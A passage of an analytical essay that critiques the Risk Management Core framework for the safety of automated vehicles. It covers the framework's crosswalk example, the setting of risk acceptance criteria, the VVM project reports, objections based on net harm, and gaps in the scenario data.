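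Counting less severe accidents would make the baseline's margin of error much smaller, because the German figures for 2011 contain about 170 zebra-crossing accidents for every fatal one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), a paper on how to decide when a self-driving car is ready for the road, recommends that a positive risk balance cover major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage, as well as deaths. But engineers who follow this advice have to weigh injuries against deaths, which is an unsolved problem.

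### A requirement without a number

After finding that the vans exceed the accepted risk, the authors set a safety goal of preventing collisions between a vehicle and a vulnerable road user at crosswalks. They derive one behavioral safety requirement from this goal: if the car detects a crosswalk, it must "reliably" detect pedestrians' intention to cross there.

The example is weakest here, because safety goals in the framework are supposed to state a required risk reduction and integrity, yet neither this goal nor the requirement contains a figure. The preceding pages contain almost everything needed to calculate one. If the car could save every pedestrian whose intention it recognizes, and the new function did no harm of its own, the acceptable miss rate would be about one in 270 of the pedestrians who would otherwise be in danger. Given the margin of error in the human baseline, that rate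 could be anywhere from about one in 50 to less than one in 10,000. An engineer choosing sensors would need to know which of these rates "reliably" means.

The wording also puts the stop in the wrong place. Nolte and colleagues want the car to infer a pedestrian's intention from the traffic situation instead of only from the distance to the crosswalk, and then to "stop at the crosswalk". But the pedestrian in their scenario is crossing between the car and the crosswalk, so a car that drives up to the crosswalk would cross the pedestrian's path before stopping. The requirement has to make the car stop before it reaches the pedestrian.

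A second round of risk analysis is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the authors do not carry it out. They state that with the new measure the hazardous event "would effectively not occur" in their catalog of two scenarios. This follows from the assumption in iteration 1 that the car always meets its specification, provided that the specification is correct. They say that to complete the iteration, engineers would have to analyze the legal norms again and work out which irregular behavior is reasonably foreseeable, for example from court cases.

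For iteration 2, the authors suggest applying guide words such as "not", "early" and "late" to the specified behavior. "Not" yields a car that fails to stop at the crosswalk, perhaps because it never detected the pedestrian. The authors don't estimate the risk of this failure because they consider the method already illustrated in iteration 1. But a missed detection is a deviation from the target behavior, so its risk belongs to f(H \ T), and calculating it would require accounting for the reliability of the detection. Without this estimate, the authors cannot add the two risks to state a residual risk and show that it is below the accepted level, which is the framework's purpose.

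Salem and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism. Their scenario is described in words, without speeds or vehicle masses, and they say it supports only rough estimates. They consider these enough to justify first changes to the specification, but say technical measures would need more detailed assessments. This is reasonable for the missing rule, which engineers would want to add whether the vans were 30 or 300 times worse than human drivers. But then the main reason to add the rule is that the engineers found the gap, and they hardly needed the numbers.

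### Sharing out one limit among many events

A positive risk balance concerns driving as a whole. In the example, the authors apply it to a single kind of event by requiring the vans to kill no more pedestrians at crosswalks per hour than human drivers do. They present this as an application of the criterion, but it is considerably stricter. In an invented city, human drivers might cause 100 deaths, 5 of them at crosswalks. Automated vehicles that caused 50 deaths over the same amount of driving, 10 of them at crosswalks, would halve the total but still fail the crosswalk test.

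If a vehicle beats human drivers in every kind of event, its overall balance is certainly positive. But the balance can be positive even if the vehicle does worse in some kinds of events, so a team that required it to do better in all of them might reject a vehicle that would save many lives. Dividing events into narrow categories also makes the limits erratic. If the true human rate at Berlin's crosswalks is one death in six years, there is a 37 percent chance that any given six-year period contains none. In that case, the same method would have set the accepted risk at zero, which no vehicle could meet. It would also set a limit at or near zero for accidents that human drivers practically never cause, such as those that begin when software brakes hard for a shadow.

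An overall limit alone, however, would permit a fleet that lowers total deaths but makes walking more dangerous. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* argues that a credible target should account for how risk is distributed, including whether vulnerable road users face more of it, and should use loss rates from comparable conditions instead of a national fatality statistic. One compromise would be to set an overall limit and a separate limit for each group of road users. These groups are large enough to have usable accident data, and engineers could still accept more risk in one pedestrian accident scenario in exchange for less in another.

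Engineers then have to divide each limit among the individual events, because a safety goal for crosswalks needs its own figure. The example in effect gives each event a share of the limit that matches its share of human drivers' accidents. Engineers could also allow more risk where it is hardest to reduce and less where a cheap measure removes most of it. Either way, the shares together must not exceed the overall limit. About 215 events, each with the limit that the authors calculated for crosswalks, would use up the EU's entire indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

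## How has the proposal been received, and what objections does it face?

The Risk Management Core's first users were in VVM, the project where it was developed. Thomas Kirschbaum of Bosch, the article's second author, presented it at a conference in July 2023, while the project was still running. According to the abstract of his talk, published by TRB, the framework was "already proving its worth" in VVM. The abstract gives two examples, the project's work on safety arguments and its trial specification of safe behavior. The preprint with the crosswalk example describes the second but does not give a residual risk. Kirschbaum also acknowledged that comparisons of identified and accepted risk still depended heavily on experience, which made some safety claims more robust than others.

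Kirschbaum works on international standards for automated vehicles, including ISO/TS 5083, and could help bring the framework into them. But in their article, Salem and colleagues leave its integration into existing standards to future work.

The supplier ZF, which employs the co-author Christian Lalitsch-Schneider, reported on its part in the work to the project's public funder. In the final report, *VVM*, Dörr, Bollmann and colleagues (2024) describe four workshops that ZF organized with TU Braunschweig. The first two covered the structure of the driving task and what the vehicle should do, and the other two covered hazards and safety goals. The partners then developed an ontology of risk and based the Risk Management Core on it. ZF helped adapt the framework and apply it to behavior specifications.

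This makes ZF a co-developer, and Dörr and colleagues say little in its report about whether the company will use the framework in its products. In their chapter on exploiting the results, they write that ZF can now use the overall VVM method to argue for the release of highly automated vehicles. They also expect results on critical scenarios and testing to be useful in the company's processes. They do not mention the Risk Management Core there, although it is part of the overall method.

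The framework is more prominent in the project's joint statement of June 2024, *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024), which makes it one of four main theses. The others concern a scenario-based model of the operational design domain, safety by design, and the structure of the safety argument. Four of the paper's ten editors, Nolte, Salem, Kirschbaum and Jan Reich, also co-wrote the article. The position paper does show support beyond the original group, because BMW, which coordinated the project with Bosch, had no author on the article. But these partners were presenting their own project's results, and their support cannot replace a trial by a manufacturer or approval authority that had no part in developing the framework.

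### Bolder claims than the article's

Galbas and colleagues claim more for the framework than Nolte and colleagues do in the article. Galbas and colleagues describe it as applicable in all phases of a vehicle's life, whereas Nolte and colleagues do not claim that it meets the needs of every level of development. Galbas and colleagues also write that it "reduces the systems risk to an accepted level" by applying criteria defined in line with society's expectations, but in the article society still has to negotiate those criteria.

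The article's wording is more accurate, because the loop only shows how much risk remains. If no affordable measure reduces the risk to the accepted level, the team may have to abandon the vehicle.

In their summary, Galbas and colleagues go further and state that the VVM approach makes it possible to "convincingly prove the safety" of an automated driving system. Their own list of open questions contradicts this. They write that engineers still need methods for combining the estimated risks of many scenarios into one estimate for the whole operational design domain. Engineers will also have to apply acceptance criteria to both the whole domain and individual scenarios. A manufacturer that cannot combine its estimates cannot show that the vehicle's total risk is below a limit, which is a central part of the proof.

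The two documents also differ on security. Nolte and colleagues leave attacks on the vehicle out of the framework, while Galbas and colleagues expect engineers to be able to merge and evaluate security requirements in the same way as safety requirements. They add that the two can conflict and that further rules must then resolve the conflict. Engineers can use tests and past failures to estimate how often a brake fails, but past frequencies are a poor guide to the probability of harm from an attack, because attackers choose their moment and adapt to defenses, and one weakness may expose a whole fleet at once.

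### The missing link to behavior specifications

Salem and colleagues ended the article with a plan to integrate the Risk Management Core formally with the Phenomenon-Signal Model, the notation of facts and rules they had used for the crosswalk. Later that year, *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) returned to the same crosswalk, but it put risk assessment out of scope in a footnote and referred readers to the earlier article.

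The second article instead provides a way to trace each rule of behavior to its source. Developers and legal experts first interpret a text such as the German traffic code and write down their assumptions. They then describe the road environment and the permitted maneuvers in two computer-readable ontologies and add if-then rules. A program called a reasoner checks the result for contradictions and works out which maneuver the rules require in a given scenario.

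The reasoner reproduces the gap from the first article, where the car stops for a pedestrian at the crosswalk but drives into one who crosses between the car and the markings. The rules were consistent in both cases. The reasoner can confirm that a specification is consistent, but people still have to judge whether the required behavior is safe.

To repair the specification, Salem and colleagues removed the condition that the pedestrian must be near the crosswalk. They point to German court decisions that in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. The car now stops for the second pedestrian, but it also stops for everyone else standing on the sidewalk close to the crossing. They suggest that later versions could consider a pedestrian's posture, so that the car stops only for people who seem to want to cross.

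A posture rule would prevent many unnecessary stops, but it would sometimes misjudge a person who is about to step into the road. Engineers would have to decide how many such errors to accept, which is the kind of question the Risk Management Core is meant to address. A formal link between the two methods could let them see how changing the rule affects the estimated risk. Salem and colleagues write that a quantitative assessment is necessary and that they did not carry one out. They also do not show how their method would fit into a larger safety process, so the second article does not provide the promised integration.

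It is also unclear whether the method would work for a complete vehicle. The tests covered two scenarios and one section of the traffic code, and developers currently have to enter the objects in each scenario by hand. The reasoner cannot detect a mistake in these entries if the result is still consistent.

### Net harm and the people who bear it

Koopman and Widen, who proposed the term "loss", object to definitions of safety built on net harm. Under such a definition, a fleet can count as safe because it reduces total harm, even if it shifts risk from one group onto another. They object to these definitions in general, not to the Risk Management Core specifically, but the objection is relevant because Nolte and colleagues' crosswalk example relies on a positive risk balance alone.

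Suppose human drivers in a city kill 10 vehicle occupants and 5 pedestrians a year, and an automated fleet that replaces them kills 4 occupants and 7 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 15 to 11, so the fleet passes a test of net harm, although walking has become more dangerous. Pedestrians might reasonably object that their risk has risen so that people in cars can be safer.

Nolte and his co-authors reply in their 2025 review that the usual definition of risk is sufficient if harm includes the violation of stakeholders' values. If fair treatment is one of these values, the two additional pedestrian deaths would count both as deaths and as a violation of fairness.

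This answers the objection that the definition is too narrow, but whether the fleet in the example passes now depends on how heavily the violation is weighted. If each additional pedestrian death carries an extra penalty of *w*, measured in deaths, the fleet's total harm is 11 + 2*w*, compared with 15 for human drivers. The fleet passes if *w* is below 2 and fails if it is above 2. Engineers cannot derive *w* from the review's definition, so most of the difficulty is now in deciding how to weigh values rather than in defining harm.

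With a separate limit for each group of road users, engineers would need neither the weight nor a broader definition of harm. If pedestrian deaths were capped at 5, the fleet would fail no matter how many occupants it saved. But someone would still have to decide which groups should have their own limit, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children or the residents of a particular district.

More everyday decisions raise the same problem. In the second article, Salem and colleagues mention that passengers may want the car to stop for pedestrians only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. If harm includes violated values, a needless stop and a disregarded right of way are both harms, and someone has to weigh them against each other. Salem and colleagues expect experts in fields such as law to resolve such conflicts. Their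 method records the decision and the assumptions behind it so that other people can challenge them, which is useful, but it does not give the experts a standard for deciding.

### Can engineers obtain the numbers?

Another objection is that the framework requires figures that nobody has. Salem and colleagues largely concede this in the article. Engineers need agreed acceptance criteria, representative data on how often scenarios occur, and detailed knowledge of the system's failure rates and performance limits. Salem and colleagues cite several ways of producing estimates. Stark and colleagues, for instance, replay accidents from databases in simulations, while Kramer and colleagues combine the probability of environmental conditions that could trigger harm with an estimate of its severity.

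In VVM, ZF's team simulated a car driving straight on at a junction where parked vehicles hide a cyclist. The team varied the visibility, the road's grip and how much of the view was blocked, then rated 100,000 versions of the scenario with four measures of criticality, or how dangerous a traffic situation is. ZF's own measure, MerLin, surrounds each road user with a safety zone and gives a score between 0 and 1 depending on how the zones overlap. Dörr and colleagues report that the four measures had different strengths.

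Such scores can show engineers which conditions make a situation worse. To convert a score of 0.8 into a risk, expressed as injuries per hour, they would also have to know how often each version of the scenario occurs on real roads and how often it leads to injury.

Conditions that occur together complicate the first of these questions. Suppose the road is slippery 10 percent of the time and visibility is poor 10 percent of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide 1 percent of the time. If the same storms cause both, they may coincide almost 10 percent of the time, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the frequency of the most dangerous combination by a factor of almost ten. ZF's researchers studied such dependencies between scenario parameters with copulas, mathematical functions that describe how variables depend on each other, apart from how often each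 value occurs. They used both drone recordings of traffic and simulated scenarios.

Engineers then have to combine the results. In simplified form:

total risk = sum over known scenarios of (frequency × average harm per occurrence) + risk from unknown scenarios

The sum counts some harm twice if the scenarios overlap, and the last term is unknown by definition. Galbas and colleagues try to address both problems with a minimal set of "core scenarios", meant to avoid overlap and represent the operational design domain with sufficient completeness. They say they have a formal proof that they can generate a sufficiently complete model of the domain, and that a later validation step shows no new scenarios turn up.

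Nolte and Salem helped edit that paper, but in the second article they and their co-authors write that proof of a sufficiently valid scenario catalog "is yet to be given". Both statements can be true if the first is about what the method can do in principle and the second is about an actual catalog. But a manufacturer needs an actual catalog, and VVM did not produce one for city driving as a whole. According to Dörr and colleagues, the project identified the relevant causes of danger for its urban intersection, but could not do so for all urban driving because it focused on that case.

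The validation step also provides less reassurance than it may seem to. Suppose that test vehicles drive for 10,000 hours without encountering a scenario that is missing from the catalog. If such encounters happen independently and at a steady rate, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that there are fewer than about three per 10,000 hours on average. If one in 3,000 of these encounters were fatal, as the authors assumed for near misses at crosswalks, unknown scenarios alone could cause up to 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is the EU's entire indicative value.

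### What the authors' colleagues did without numbers

Members of the Braunschweig group faced the shortage of data themselves when they had to decide whether four prototypes from the research project UNICARagil were safe enough to show to the public. The prototypes drove without drivers on a test track in May 2023, three of them with passengers. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes how the project approved the demonstration. Graubohm and Maurer also co-wrote *The Risk Management Core*, but it cites *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* only for the definition of a hazard log.

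The team rated severity, exposure and controllability as in ISO 26262, rather than estimating the risk numerically, and converted the resulting ASIL into one of five "research safety integrity levels". These ran from level 0, for which careful safety work was considered enough, to level 4, for a very high risk. The team did not link the levels to permissible failure rates or prescribed test methods, because it could not expect its new components to be as dependable as those of production cars. Loba and colleagues state that the approach assumes conscientious development according to these levels reduces the overall risk to a reasonable threshold.

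This is the kind of implicit risk management that the Risk Management Core was meant to replace. Graubohm and Maurer had not necessarily rejected their own proposal, which existed only as a preprint when the demonstration took place. Loba and colleagues also name alternatives to their risk levels as a possible improvement. But the case shows that engineers tend to fall back on implicit risk management when they have a new vehicle and no failure statistics.

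The team had other ways to limit the danger. It released the prototypes in five stages, starting with manual driving at about 5 km/h, and kept outsiders away from the vehicles' paths. Marshals beside the track could stop a prototype by radio. An independent certification agency reviewed the safety work, and a committee decided on each release using documents that, for the public demonstration, ran to about 700 pages per prototype. These precautions made a qualitative judgment of risk easier to defend, but many depend on control over the surroundings. A robotaxi company cannot close every street or post a marshal at every crossing, so it has more need of risk estimates.

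Engineers who lack precise figures and use risk classes in the Risk Management Core instead would have to explain what each class means and why a measure moves a hazard from one class to another. Otherwise, they would rely on the same unstated judgments that Nolte and colleagues criticize in the ASIL.

Better data would reduce the problem. Galbas and colleagues propose a shared scenario database, run by an independent body and organized like GIDAS, a German accident database. It would contain types of scenario and the range of values each parameter can take. To support risk estimates, it would also have to record how often those values occur and in which combinations. Galbas and colleagues also warn that repeating the whole safety process after every update would make automated driving uneconomical. Manufacturers will therefore need a reliable way to tell which of their estimates an update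 affects.
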